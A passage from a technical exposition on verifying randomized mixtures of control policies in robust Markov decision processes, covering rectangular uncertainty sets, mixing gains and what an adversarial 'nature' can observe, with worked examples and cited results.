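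The lottery needs only n memory states in this example, one for each policy it might have drawn. Any equivalent policy that randomizes only its actions needs at least 2^n − 1. With 20 policies, that is over a million states instead of 20. The difference in storage is smaller, about 20 bits instead of 5, but a verifier that has to examine every memory state would have to examine over a million.

If the components themselves randomize, a finite-memory equivalent of this kind may not exist. Main and Randour give an example with a single state and two actions, a and b. One policy tosses a fair coin between them at every step, and the other always takes b. An even lottery between the two never takes a with probability 1/2, yet after any number k of b's in a row there is still some chance that it will take a next, namely

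1 / (2(2^k + 1)).

A policy with finitely many memory states has only finitely many action probabilities. If its probability of taking a is always positive, that probability has a smallest value, so the policy will eventually take a with probability 1. The lottery satisfies the specification "never take a" with probability 1/2, but a program that keeps the chance of a above any fixed positive floor satisfies it with probability 0. Rounding a very small chance down to zero is much less harmful here, because after 30 b's in a row, the probability that the lottery drew the coin-tossing policy is below one in a billion.

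### When memoryless blending helps

Forgetting the draw doesn't always lower the value. In Grand-Clément's Example 4.4, the agent keeps choosing between two actions until one of them takes it out of the start state. In model 1, action 1 takes it out with a total return of 1, while action 2 yields nothing and keeps it there. In model 2, the roles are reversed and the return is 4. The discount factor is 1/2, so each wasted step halves the return.

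A memoryless policy that takes action 1 with probability x has a value of 2x/(1 + x) in model 1 and 8(1 − x)/(2 − x) in model 2. Setting x = 1/3 matches both the even lottery's state-action frequencies in model 1 and its value of 0.5 there. In model 2, the same policy has a value of 3.2, while the lottery has a value of 2.

| How the agent chooses | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
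| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Even lottery, held once | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Action 1 with probability 1/3 at every step | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Action 1 first, then action 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The lottery does poorly because an agent that draws the wrong policy repeats the same useless action forever. An agent that draws again at every step will soon try the other action. Switching was fatal in the two-room example, but here it lets the agent recover from a wrong draw. Flipping a fair coin at every step does better than the lottery in both models.

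Choosing the best odds doesn't change the ranking. The best lottery between these two policies draws "always action 1" with probability 0.8 and guarantees 0.8. The best memoryless policy, with x at about 0.87, guarantees about 0.93. Trying action 1 and then switching guarantees 1, which no policy can beat because it is the highest possible value in model 1.

Bounds on the components alone don't show whether a memoryless blend will be better or worse than the lottery. Here, both components have a worst-case value of 0, so the averaged bound is 0 and every policy in the table satisfies it. In the two-room example, both component bounds were 1, and the blended policies fell far short of them.

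### What to deploy

The proof applies only if the deployed system gives every run the same probability as the lottery does. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw one policy using the agreed weights, store the choice, and run that policy to the end with its memory intact. The alternative is to deploy the reweighted policy, which has to record both its actions and its observations and update the weights after every step.

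Even small departures from drawing once can make the system less safe. If the two-room controller restarts between the moves in 10% of runs, loses the stored result and draws again, half of those runs will end unsafely. The system is then safe with probability 0.95, although both of its policies are certified safe with probability 1. Averaging the policies' outputs instead of drawing one policy can also be unsafe. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command may steer straight into it.

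Redrawing the policy for each new run is fine, as long as the operator and the verifier define "run" the same way. If the specification covers a year of operation, redrawing the policy every morning is per-step randomization with day-long steps, and its guarantee needs a separate proof.

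## How rectangularity changes the result for a mixture

The averaged bound holds for every model set, but the mixing gain depends on the set's shape. A gain arises when no single model in the set is worst for every component. If the set contains a model that combines the bad parts of all the others, that model is worst for every component and the gain disappears. Rectangularity describes how freely parts of different models can be combined within the set. Most verification methods assume it, even when the engineer's uncertainty doesn't have that form.

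### Which probabilities nature can choose separately

A row lists the probabilities of the possible next states for one state and one action. A world model consists of one row for each state and action. Suilen and colleagues use a small problem with three uncertain probabilities to illustrate how rows can depend on each other. In state s0, action a leads to s1 with probability x, and action b leads there with probability y. The only action in state s2 leads back to s0 with probability z.

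| Permitted values | Kind of set |
|---|---|
| x, y and z each anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 | state-action rectangular |
| x from 0.1 to 0.4, y = 2x, z from 0.1 to 0.9 | state rectangular |
| x from 0.1 to 0.4, y = 2x, z = x | non-rectangular |

A set is state-action rectangular if it is a Cartesian product with one set of rows for each state-action pair, so nature can choose each row independently. Interval models have this form. A set is state rectangular if nature can choose independently for each state, though rows within a state may depend on each other. For example, when y = 2x and z is free, nature must choose the rows for a and b together, but this choice does not affect s2. Every state-action rectangular set is also state rectangular. When z = x, the set has neither property because a choice in s0 also fixes what happens in s2.

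An exercise by Grand-Clément gives a test for state rectangularity. We build a third model from any two in the set by copying all the rows for each state from one or the other. The set is state rectangular if and only if it always contains the third model. Lists of complete models usually fail this test. For example, if we combine one finch expert's rows for the low-persistence state with another expert's rows for the high-persistence state, we get a model that none of the four experts proposed.

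The rectangular hull of a set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Of its two versions, the state hull allows every combination of models across states, and the state-action hull allows every combination across individual rows. With two states, four actions and four experts, the state hull of the finch list can contain 4² = 16 models, and the state-action hull can contain 4⁸ = 65,536. For the set with y = 2x and z = x, z varies from 0.1 to 0.4 independently of x in the state hull. In the state-action hull, y also varies freely from 0.2 to 0.8.

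### Why verifiers assume rectangularity

Rectangularity lets a program find a policy's worst case one state at a time. For a memoryless policy π and a state-action rectangular set, the worst-case values V(s) satisfy

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) × min [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and the minimum is over the permitted rows for s and a. The program starts from a guess for V, computes the right side for every state, and repeats with the result. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so for γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 sweeps. For a state rectangular set, the minimum moves outside the sum over actions, because nature has to choose all the rows of a state together.

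Grand-Clément explains why this works by treating nature as the decision-maker. Once the policy is fixed, only nature has choices left, so it faces a Markov decision process. Its actions in a state are the permitted rows, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Rectangularity ensures that nature's choice in one state does not limit its choice in another, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

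If the set isn't rectangular, the program still converges, but to the worst case over the hull. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1, affects two states. The run starts in each of these states with probability 1/2, and only the first step earns a reward. Under the best policy, the expected reward is 1 − p from one state and p − 0.5 from the other, which averages 0.25 for every p. The state-by-state method uses p = 1 for the first state and p = 0 for the second, giving worst cases of 0 and −0.5, so it returns −0.25. This is the same inequality as for mixtures, with a random starting state in place of the lottery.

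*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that a cleverer kind of model set cannot avoid the problem in full generality. Among compact sets that are also convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their models, only the state rectangular ones (which include the state-action rectangular ones) make the state-by-state method exact for every memoryless policy, reward function, starting distribution and discount factor.

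Their proof relies on a property they call simultaneous solvability. A set of models has this property if, whenever each state is assigned a cost that is linear in that state's rows, a single model in the set minimizes all of these costs at once. The method is exact in general only if the set has this property. The set in the random-start example lacks it, because one state's cost is lowest at p = 1 and the other's at p = 0. A convex set with the property must contain every combination of the states' extreme rows, so it is a product.

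If the set of possible models is not convex, the method can be exact even when the set is not rectangular, but such cases are of little practical use. Grand-Clément and colleagues take two states with one unknown probability each and allow the four combinations of 0 and 1, plus the point where both equal 1/2. This set is not rectangular, but the method is still exact because one of the four combinations is always at least as bad as the extra point.

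### Bounds computed on the hull

Since the hull contains the original set, a policy's worst case over the hull cannot be higher than its worst case over the original. The state-action hull contains the state hull, so for every policy π

W(π) on the state-action hull ≤ W(π) on the state hull ≤ W(π) on the original set.

Averaging preserves these inequalities, so an engineer can verify each component on either hull, average the results using the lottery's weights, and get a valid bound for the lottery on the original set.

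However, the bound may be very loose. In the earlier two-room example, "always left" and "always right" were both safe with probability 1 in both worlds. The state hull of these worlds contains eight models, because the rows for the start, room U and room V can each come from either world. One of the eight takes the start from world 1 and both rooms from world 2. In that model, "always left" enters U, where only right is safe, and "always right" enters V, where only left is safe. Both policies fail with certainty, so their bounds on the hull are 0, and the lottery's worst case there is also 0.

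Choosing each move by tossing a fair coin is safe with probability 1/2 in all eight models, because each room still has exactly one safe move. A verifier that used the state hull would therefore rank this policy above two policies that never fail in either of the worlds the engineer considered possible. The state hull gives valid lower bounds, but it can put policies in the wrong order. On the state-action hull, both moves can be unsafe in both rooms, so no policy has a guarantee above 0.

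### How the hull can erase the mixing gain

In the earlier single-decision case, action a succeeds with probability p and action b with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. An even lottery between them guarantees a success probability of 1/2. Under the state-action hull, the two success probabilities can vary separately, so both can be 0 and the lottery's guarantee falls to 0.

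| Policy | Worst case on the original set | Worst case on the state-action hull |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 0 |
| Always b | 0 | 0 |
| Even lottery | 1/2 | 0 |

The component bounds are the same in both columns, so the loss of the gain can't be detected from them. In the example of the two advisers, who put p at 0.8 and 0.3, the hull contains a model in which action 1 succeeds with probability 0.3 and action 2 with probability 0.2, so the even lottery's worst case falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which equals the averaged bound.

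The state hull would have kept both gains. Only one state in these problems has uncertain rows, so allowing separate choices for different states adds nothing. The gains depend on whether the verifier keeps the link between the two actions.

Such links also occur in sets estimated from data. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) studies sets in which each state has a budget that limits the total deviation from the estimated rows across all actions. Suppose that two actions each have an estimated success probability of 0.8, and nature may lower these probabilities by at most 0.4 in total. Against a policy that always takes one action, nature uses the whole budget on that action and lowers its success probability to 0.4. An even lottery halves the effect of every reduction, so its worst case is 0.6 however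 nature divides the budget. On the state-action hull, nature can lower both probabilities by the full 0.4 at once, so the lottery guarantees only 0.4.

Ho and colleagues say that the model is less conservative, and typically leads to better policies, when nature can't choose each action's row freely. This restriction can also preserve a gain from lotteries that would not appear under the state-action hull.

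However, a link between actions produces a gain only if making the model worse for one component makes it better for another. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one action leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but at most 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action is worth 4.5 when ξ = 0.5, and always taking the second is worth about 6.2. Both policies are worth nothing at ξ = 0. Because they share this worst model, no lottery between them has a gain.

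### Components that share no uncertain row

The mixing gain is zero whenever the set is state-action rectangular and no two components use the same uncertain row under any model in the set. This is why the gain disappears in the example with p and 1 − p.

To prove this, let M_i be a worst model for component i. We build a new model by copying from each M_i the uncertain rows that component i might use, then filling the remaining places with any permitted rows. The copied rows don't conflict because no two components might use the same uncertain row. The new model belongs to the set because the set is state-action rectangular. Component i produces the same runs with the same probabilities in the new model as in M_i, so its value in the new model is W(π_i). The new model is therefore worst for every component at once, which is the condition for zero gain. The proof also holds for components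 with memory.

One plan for the finch always manages fire and grazing, and another always puts up nesting boxes. Because the two plans never take the same action, a verifier that works on the state-action hull will find no gain from a lottery between them, whatever the experts' figures are. A verifier that works on the original list of four experts will find a gain unless one expert's model is the worst for both plans.

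If the components share uncertain rows, memoryless policies in interval models allow a finer test. It relies on a fact that Wang, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use in *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions*: under state rectangularity, each memoryless policy has a single model that is worst from every starting state. In an interval model, nature favors the next states with the lowest worst-case values. If the rewards don't depend on the next state, its choice depends only on the order of these values.

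Suppose that, for every shared uncertain row, all the components that use it rank the possible next states in the same order. Then the same choice of row is worst for all of them, so a single model is worst for every component and the gain is zero. A gain in such a set therefore requires at least one uncertain step where the components disagree about which next state is worse. Disagreement doesn't guarantee a gain, since the step might matter very little or the starting state might never lead to it. Checking for disagreement takes little extra computation, because the state-by-state method already computes a worst-case value for every state.

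### When a gain survives

Mixing does help in the following state-action rectangular set. Every policy takes the same first step, which leads to state u with an unknown probability q between 0 and 1, and otherwise to state v. Nothing else is uncertain. A run succeeds if the agent then acts correctly. Policy A acts correctly only in u, and policy B only in v.

A succeeds with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, so each has a worst-case value of 0. An even lottery between them succeeds with probability 1/2 for every q. Both components depend on the same uncertain row, and they rank u and v in opposite orders. The same q applies to both, so no value of q makes both fail.

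In this example, however, a policy that acts correctly in both states does better than the lottery, because it succeeds with probability 1 whatever q is. More generally, some memoryless deterministic policy always achieves the best guarantee over a state-action rectangular set, as explained below. A lottery may have a better guarantee over such a set than any of its components, but never a better one than the best deterministic policy. It is therefore mainly useful for reaching a compromise between parties, or for getting a better guarantee from a limited stock of verified policies.

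An agent can also combine memoryless policies without any randomness. In each state, the new policy does what the component with the highest worst-case value in that state would do. For any state-rectangular set, the new policy's guarantee is at least as high as every component's, from every starting state. After the agent follows the selected component for one step, the highest worst-case value among the components in the next state is at least as high as that component's own. Switching to the best component there therefore can't lower the guarantee, and the same is true of each later switch.

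In the example, this procedure takes A's action in u and B's action in v, which gives the policy that always succeeds. However, the procedure doesn't always beat a lottery. When the success probabilities are p and 1 − p, there is only one decision, so the combined policy has to choose a or b. Its guarantee is 0, while the lottery's is 1/2.

### Uncertainty with common causes

The rows of a real model often depend on the same few causes. For example, several of a patient's transition probabilities may depend on one unknown risk factor. A model can represent this by making each row a fixed weighted average of a few underlying distributions, which nature chooses separately. Grand-Clément and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty set r-rectangular, where r is the number of underlying distributions. Despite the name, it need not be state or state-action rectangular.

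They show that when the rewards don't depend on the next state, a memoryless policy has the same worst case over an r-rectangular set as over its state-action hull, which makes the worst case easy to compute. They conclude that r-rectangular sets describe the uncertainty more realistically but do not give a different assessment of a policy's performance.

That conclusion does not extend to lotteries, which require memory of the draw. In a variant of the example with u and v, two actions are available at the start, and both lead to u with the same unknown probability q. Policy A takes the first action and then acts correctly only in u. Policy B takes the second and then acts correctly only in v. Each has a worst-case value of 0 on both the original set and its state-action hull, as their theorem requires. The even lottery guarantees 1/2 on the original set. On the hull, nature can send A to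 v and B to u, so the whole gain from mixing is lost, even though the hull gives the exact worst-case value of each policy.

### Storing the draw in the state

Most tools expect a single policy, so an engineer who wants to verify the lottery directly can add the result of the draw to the state. The enlarged model has a copy of every state for each component, such as (A, u) and (B, u). A first random step selects the copy, and from then on the agent follows the policy named in its state. This represents the lottery correctly in any single world model.

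Under uncertainty, however, a state-by-state calculation treats (A, u) and (B, u) as different states and lets nature choose different rows for them. In effect, nature becomes the freer opponent described earlier, who chooses a model after seeing the draw. If the original set is state-action rectangular and the components are memoryless, the calculation therefore returns exactly the averaged worst case, Σ λ_i W(π_i), for any weights. The same holds for a state rectangular set. In the example with u and v, the calculation returns 0, although the lottery's true worst case is 1/2. If the original set isn't rectangular, the result is the average of the component bounds computed on the hull, which may be even lower than the averaged worst case.

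The result is valid, but the engineer could have obtained the same bound with less work by averaging the separate bounds. It could also be misleading, because someone who sees that the two methods agree might conclude that mixing has no gain. They agree because of how the tool treats the enlarged model, and would do so however large the gain was.

To recover the gain, the calculation would have to use the same rows for every copy of a state. But this constraint links different states of the enlarged model, so the enlarged set is no longer rectangular and the state-by-state method is no longer exact. The exact value then requires other methods, which can be much slower.

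### Which kinds of policy are sufficient

Rectangularity also determines whether the best guarantee requires randomness or memory. A kind of policy is sufficient if it always includes one with the best possible guarantee. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out which kinds are sufficient for discounted rewards when nature picks one model for the whole run, and Suilen and colleagues summarize the results.

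| Model set | Sufficient if the set is convex | Sufficient if it is not convex |
|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | memoryless, deterministic | memoryless, deterministic |
| State rectangular | memoryless, randomized | with memory, randomized |
| Non-rectangular | with memory, randomized | with memory, randomized |

A finite list of complete models is not convex and is usually non-rectangular, so it generally belongs in the bottom right cell. A mixture is equivalent to a randomized policy with memory, so the cells where such policies are needed are also the ones where a mixture might achieve a guarantee that no memoryless policy can.

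The two equations for worst-case values explain the difference between the first two rows of the table. In a state-action rectangular set, nature minimizes separately for each action. Let m(a) be the worst-case value of taking action a and then continuing with the policy. A randomized policy gets the weighted average of the m(a) values, which cannot be higher than the largest of them, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the action with the largest m(a).

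In a state-rectangular set, nature must choose the rows for all the actions together, without seeing which action the agent draws. The agent's value is the minimum of an average over actions, which can be higher than the minimum for any single action, so the mixing gain can also occur within a single state.

The agent rarely needs to randomize over many actions. Grand-Clément proves that, for a convex state rectangular set, the agent needs at most d + 1 actions in each state, where d is the dimension of the set of rows for that state. If a single unknown number such as p determines all of those rows, two actions are enough, even if dozens are available.

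Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows the role of convexity. As in the earlier problem of leaving the start state, the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, and the discount factor is 1/2. Action 1 now succeeds with probability p, for a return of 1, and action 2 succeeds with probability 1 − p, for a return of 2. In the original example, p can be any value from 0 to 1, so the set is convex. The table compares this set with one containing only p = 0 and p = 1.

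| Policy | Guarantee if p is 0 or 1 | Guarantee if p is anywhere from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Best lottery between these two | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best memoryless policy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Action 1 once, then always action 2 | 1 | 0.83 |

The best lottery draws "always action 1" with probability 2/3. The best memoryless policy takes action 1 with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, at every attempt. The memoryless policy's guarantee is the same for both sets, because its lowest value is always at p = 0 or p = 1.

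The result for the policy with memory depends much more on which set is correct. If p must be 0 or 1, a single failure of action 1 proves that p is 0, so action 2 is certain to work. If p can also take intermediate values, a failure proves much less. The worst p for this policy is then about 0.59, where action 1 often fails and action 2 then fails more often than not.

For the convex set, no policy of any kind, including a lottery, has a higher guarantee than the best memoryless one. So if the agent can randomize at every attempt, it has no reason to draw a policy in advance.

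## What nature can observe: the weights, the past actions or the draw

In the worst cases so far, nature knew the policies and the lottery's weights, picked one world model and kept it for the whole run. But real environments sometimes respond to what a system does. For example, feral cats that survive one season of trapping may be harder to trap in the next.

Fixed nature picks one model for the whole run, while time-varying nature may pick again at every step. The lottery's worst-case value also depends on what time-varying nature can see when it picks. It may know only the weights, or it may also see past states and actions, or those plus the current action, or all of these plus the result of the draw. Nature can ignore extra information, so seeing more can only lower the worst-case value or leave it unchanged.

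### A betting game with ten rounds

In each of ten rounds, the agent bets on heads or tails and nature chooses a side. The round pays 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Policy A always bets heads and policy B always bets tails. Each has a worst-case value of 0, so the averaged bound is also 0. The table gives the worst-case average payment per round for an even lottery between A and B, and for an agent that tosses a fair coin before every bet.

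| What nature can do | Lottery between A and B | Fresh coin every round |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one side for all ten rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Choose a side each round, after seeing past bets | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Also see the current bet | 0 | 0 |
| Also see the lottery's draw | 0 | 0 |

The lottery does badly in the second row because the first bet reveals the draw. Nature has to guess in round 1, so the lottery averages 0.5 in that round, but nature then makes it lose the next nine. Flipping a fresh coin each round still averages 0.5 unless nature can see the current bet, because past bets don't reveal the next one.

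The damage comes from nature reacting to the bets, not from the side changing between rounds. If nature varies the side on a schedule set in advance, the lottery still averages 0.5, because exactly one of the two policies wins each round.

Redrawing the policy more often limits what nature can learn. If the agent in the betting game redraws every k rounds, only the first round of each block pays anything, so the average payoff is 0.5/k. That is 0.1 for blocks of five rounds and 0.25 for blocks of two. Redrawing is harmless in this game because each round is independent of what the agent did before, but in the two-room example, redrawing between the moves made two safe policies unsafe. An operator who expects the environment to react would therefore want to redraw as often as the component proofs allow, usually at the start of each verified run.

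### The averaged bound when nature reacts

To extend the original proof of the averaged bound, we replace the world model M with a strategy κ, a rule that sets nature's transition probabilities after each history. The probability of a run is still a policy factor times a second factor, which now depends on κ. If κ doesn't depend on the draw, this second factor is the same for every component, so the lottery's value is Σ λ_i V(π_i, κ), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

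If nature sees the draw, it is the freer opponent described earlier and can treat each component differently. The bound still holds, but the mixing gain is zero.

In both cases, the component bounds have to hold against the nature the lottery will face. If a verifier assumes a weaker nature, the averaged bound can fail. Suppose an agent tries twice to get through a gate. Gate 1 is open with probability p and gate 2 with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. The score is the share of tries that find the gate open. One policy tries gate 1 and then gate 2, and the other tries them in reverse order.

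If p is fixed, each policy scores (p + 1 − p)/2 = 0.5 for any p. If p may change between tries, nature can close each gate as the agent reaches it, and the score is 0.

| What nature can do | Each policy alone | Even lottery | Mixing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one p for both tries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change p on a schedule set in advance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change p after seeing the first try | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
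| See each try before choosing p | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A verifier that assumed a fixed p would certify both policies at 0.5, so the averaged bound would also be 0.5. But the lottery scores only 0.25 against a nature that reacts to the first try.

The last column shows that the gain can grow when nature gets stronger. Letting p change on a schedule raises the gain from 0 to 0.5, because it lowers both policies' worst cases to their minimum without affecting the lottery's. After that, each extra piece of information nature gets reduces the gain. In general, the gain can't grow when nature learns more and the policies' worst cases don't change.

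### Seeing the current action

In an example from the survey by Suilen and colleagues, nature can lower the agent's expected reward by 20 points if it sees just the current action. The agent chooses between actions a and b, and nature chooses a number x between 0.1 and 0.9 that affects both. The expected reward is 100 − 50x for a and 50 + 50x for b. If nature can't see the action, its best choice is x = 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 75 for either action. If it can, it chooses x = 0.9 against a and x = 0.1 against b, and the expected reward is 55 either way.

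The difference between these values is also a mixing gain. "Always a" and "always b" each have a worst-case value of 55, because nature knows the policy and can predict a constant action without seeing it. An even lottery between them has an expected reward of 75 for every x. The lottery therefore gains 20 over its components if nature chooses x without seeing the action, and gains nothing if nature sees the action first.

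Whether nature should see the action depends on the application. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) discusses a shop that orders stock each day without knowing the next day's demand. A nature that sees the order could make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Real customers don't know what the shop ordered, so the paper lets demand depend on the current stock but not on the new order. Under this assumption, a lottery between a cautious ordering policy and a bold one could have a gain that would vanish if nature saw each order.

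### Three models of a changing nature

Grand-Clément describes three versions of time-varying nature. All three see the complete past but differ in what they know about the present when they choose the next transition probabilities.

| Model | What nature sees before choosing | Set that gives a stationary policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | past, current state and current action | state-action hull |
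| 2 | past and current state | state hull |
| 3 | past only | no hull in general |

The last column refers to stationary policies, Grand-Clément's term for memoryless policies. For such a policy, the worst case against Model 1 equals the worst case against a fixed nature that may pick any model in the state-action hull. The same is true of Model 2 and the state hull. This is because nature in Model 1 chooses one row at a time, knowing the state and action, so the original set restricts each row but links between rows have no effect. In Model 2, nature chooses all the rows of the current state together, so only links within a state still matter.

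Earlier, using the hulls simplified verification and gave a valid but loose bound. But if the environment really can change at every step and react to the current state, the bound computed on the state hull is exact for a stationary policy.

If the original set is state rectangular, Models 2 and 3 are equivalent, and if it is state-action rectangular, all three models are. For other sets, Model 3 is harder to analyze because nature has to work from the probabilities of the agent's possible current states. Grand-Clément uses methods for partially observed decision problems to find nature's best strategy.

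Model 3 can still be much worse for the agent than fixed nature. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and one action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. Nature chooses the probability λ of going to the first state, which has to be the same from both states. Time-varying nature can alternate between λ = 0 and λ = 1 so that the agent moves at every step and never earns anything. Fixed nature must keep the same λ throughout, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its best choice is about 0.47, which leaves the agent with about 4.99 of a possible 10.

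Grand-Clément states the results on policy evaluation only for stationary policies. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) also considers only memoryless policies when it shows that a policy's exact worst case over a state-action rectangular set defined by linear inequalities can be computed in polynomial time. A lottery has to remember which policy it drew, so these theorems usually don't cover it, even if they cover every component.

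Ignoring this restriction can produce an invalid guarantee. In the betting game, all the uncertainty concerns one state, so the model set is its own state hull. The lottery between A and B averages 0.5 per round against a fixed model from that hull but 0.05 against Model 2, so applying the theorem to the lottery would overstate its guarantee tenfold. The safe procedure is to compute each stationary component's bound on the hull that matches the assumed nature, then average the bounds.

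The same thing happens in the earlier example with the states Good and Bad, where p is either 0 or 1. Against fixed nature, a lottery held once was worth about 2.37, and a policy that learned from its first move was worth about 4.29. If nature may choose p again at every visit to the start, both are worth 0.45, because nature can predict every choice after the first. A fair coin toss at every visit is still worth 2.37, and Grand-Clément shows that it is optimal against this nature.

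Learning can therefore help either the agent or nature. If nature is fixed, the agent can learn which model it is in and exploit that model. According to Wang and colleagues, this ability is why the state-by-state method fails in their counterexamples. They also construct a learning policy for fixed nature that is close to optimal when the discount factor is near 1. If nature may change, the agent cannot learn anything lasting about it, but nature can learn which policy the lottery drew.

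### When fixed and time-varying nature are equally bad

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proves that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value against fixed and time-varying nature if the model set is state-action rectangular. This holds even if time-varying nature sees the whole past and the current action, and the model set need not be convex.

A stationary policy behaves the same way each time the agent returns to a given state, so nature faces the same future on every visit. A choice of probabilities that was worst for the agent on the first visit is still worst on later ones, and nature gains nothing by changing it. Iyengar's result concerns discounted rewards, but Suilen and colleagues note a similar one for the probability of reaching a given state in interval models without actions. Safety specifications are usually closer to this kind of probability than to a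 discounted reward.

Both conditions are necessary. The policies in the gate example lose their guarantee because p links the two gates, so the set isn't state-action rectangular. They would lose it even if the state recorded which try came next, making both policies stationary.

A lottery can fail the other condition. In an earlier example with a state-action rectangular set, the first step led to state u with an unknown probability q and otherwise to state v. Policy A acted correctly only in u, and policy B only in v. Suppose this process repeats forever, each correct action gives a reward of 1, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

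Against a fixed q, an even lottery between A and B earns 0.5 per round on average, for a total of 5. If nature can change q after seeing past actions, it identifies the policy in the first round. It then always sends A to v and B to u, so the total falls to 0.5. Seeing the current action as well wouldn't help nature, because A and B take the same first step. If nature saw the draw, the total would be 0. Each policy on its own is worth 0 whether q is fixed or varies over time, as Iyengar's result implies.

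Interval models are state-action rectangular, and verified policies are often memoryless. In this most common case, a bound proved for a policy against a fixed nature also holds against a nature that changes and sees everything the agent does. The average of several such bounds therefore holds against every nature in this section, including one that sees the draw. Any claim of a mixing gain, however, has to specify what nature can see.

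### Choosing a realistic nature

Iyengar compares road and data networks, both with uncertain delays. Road conditions may change before a vehicle returns to the same junction, so it is reasonable to let nature choose again. A data network works so much faster that its delays may hardly change between visits, so a fixed nature may describe it better. Teaching slides from the PRISM project likewise describe whether nature can choose again as a modelling decision that depends, for example, on the timing of events.

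A changing nature can also contradict what the engineer knows. Iyengar adapts a well-known experiment with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its color. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportion. If nature could use one proportion for the announcement and another for the final color, the chance of red could be anywhere from 1/9 to 1. To get 1/9, nature first chooses a proportion with no blue balls, so the ball is "not green" with probability 1/3. It then switches to one where all 60 are blue, so a ball that isn't green is red with probability 1/3.

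However, an environment can behave like a reactive nature even with no opponent. Wang and colleagues note that if the agent can't observe everything that affects the outcome, the environment will seem to depend on the past. For example, a patient who has built up a tolerance to a drug responds less to the next dose, and if the model leaves out tolerance, its probabilities will appear to change in response to the treatment. For such cases they suggest a nature that can react to history. They also warn that a nature that is too strong makes policies needlessly cautious, while one that is too weak misses changes the agent will meet.

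For a lottery, a nature that observes only the weights is enough if the environment can't respond differently to each policy based on its past actions, though this nature may still need to vary over time. If the environment can respond this way, the gain computed for a fixed nature may disappear soon after the policies start to behave differently.

### A draw that leaks or depends on the world

The draw can leak to the environment even if the environment doesn't respond to past actions. For example, a controller might write the draw to a log that others can read, or someone might guess the seed that determines the random number generator's output.

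Earlier, an even lottery between two policies succeeded with probability 0.65 in both of two models, while the averaged bound was 0.45. Suppose that nature learns the draw before choosing a model with probability ε, and that a leak is equally likely whichever policy the controller draws. The lottery's worst case is then

(1 − ε) × 0.65 + ε × 0.45.

With a 10% chance of a leak, this is 0.63. In general, a leak with probability ε multiplies the mixing gain by 1 − ε, so occasional leaks reduce the gain only slightly. The averaged bound holds even if nature always observes the draw.

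The opposite dependence, in which the world affects the draw, is more serious. In that example, policy A succeeds with probability 0.9 in model 1 and 0.5 in model 2, and policy B with probability 0.4 in model 1 and 0.8 in model 2. Suppose they control a delivery drone, and the operator chooses between them by the clock instead of a coin, using A before noon and B after. Half the flights leave in the morning, so each policy flies half the time. If mornings have the weather of model 2 and afternoons that of model 1, each policy always flies in its own worst conditions, and success over the day averages 0.45, which equals the averaged bound.

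For afternoon flights alone, the figure is 0.40. This is below the averaged bound because the odds in the afternoon are no longer even: the clock always selects B. The proof needs each policy to have its agreed weight in every model, and here the weights are right only on average over the two models. If the world can influence the draw without limit, the only remaining guarantee is the lowest component bound, 0.40 in this case. (With the opposite weather pattern, the same clock would do better than a fair coin, but a worst-case guarantee can't count on that.)

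The operator can prevent the second problem by drawing from a source that the environment doesn't affect, such as a physical coin or a hardware generator. The calculations here require only that the coin and the world be independent, not that a fair coin remove uncertainty about the world, which decision theorists dispute. To protect the mixing gain as well, the operator has to hide the result from anything that could respond to it. Even perfect secrecy stops helping once the actions reveal which policy is running.

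## What the guarantee promises before and after the draw

In the example with policies A and B, choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees success with probability 0.65. After the toss, the guarantee drops to 0.5 if the controller runs A and to 0.4 if it runs B.

It is odd that the draw can only lower the guarantee, since the outcome of a gamble can usually raise or lower its value. An even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, for example, is worth 50 dollars on average before the toss and either 100 dollars or nothing after it. The two guarantees after the draw average 0.45, which is the averaged bound, so the whole mixing gain of 0.20 is lost.

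Both figures are correct. Before the toss, a run has a 0.65 probability of success in both models. After B is drawn, the probability in model 1 is 0.4. But someone who has to authorize or insure the run needs to know which figure to use. Economists have argued about a very similar case since 1961.

### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

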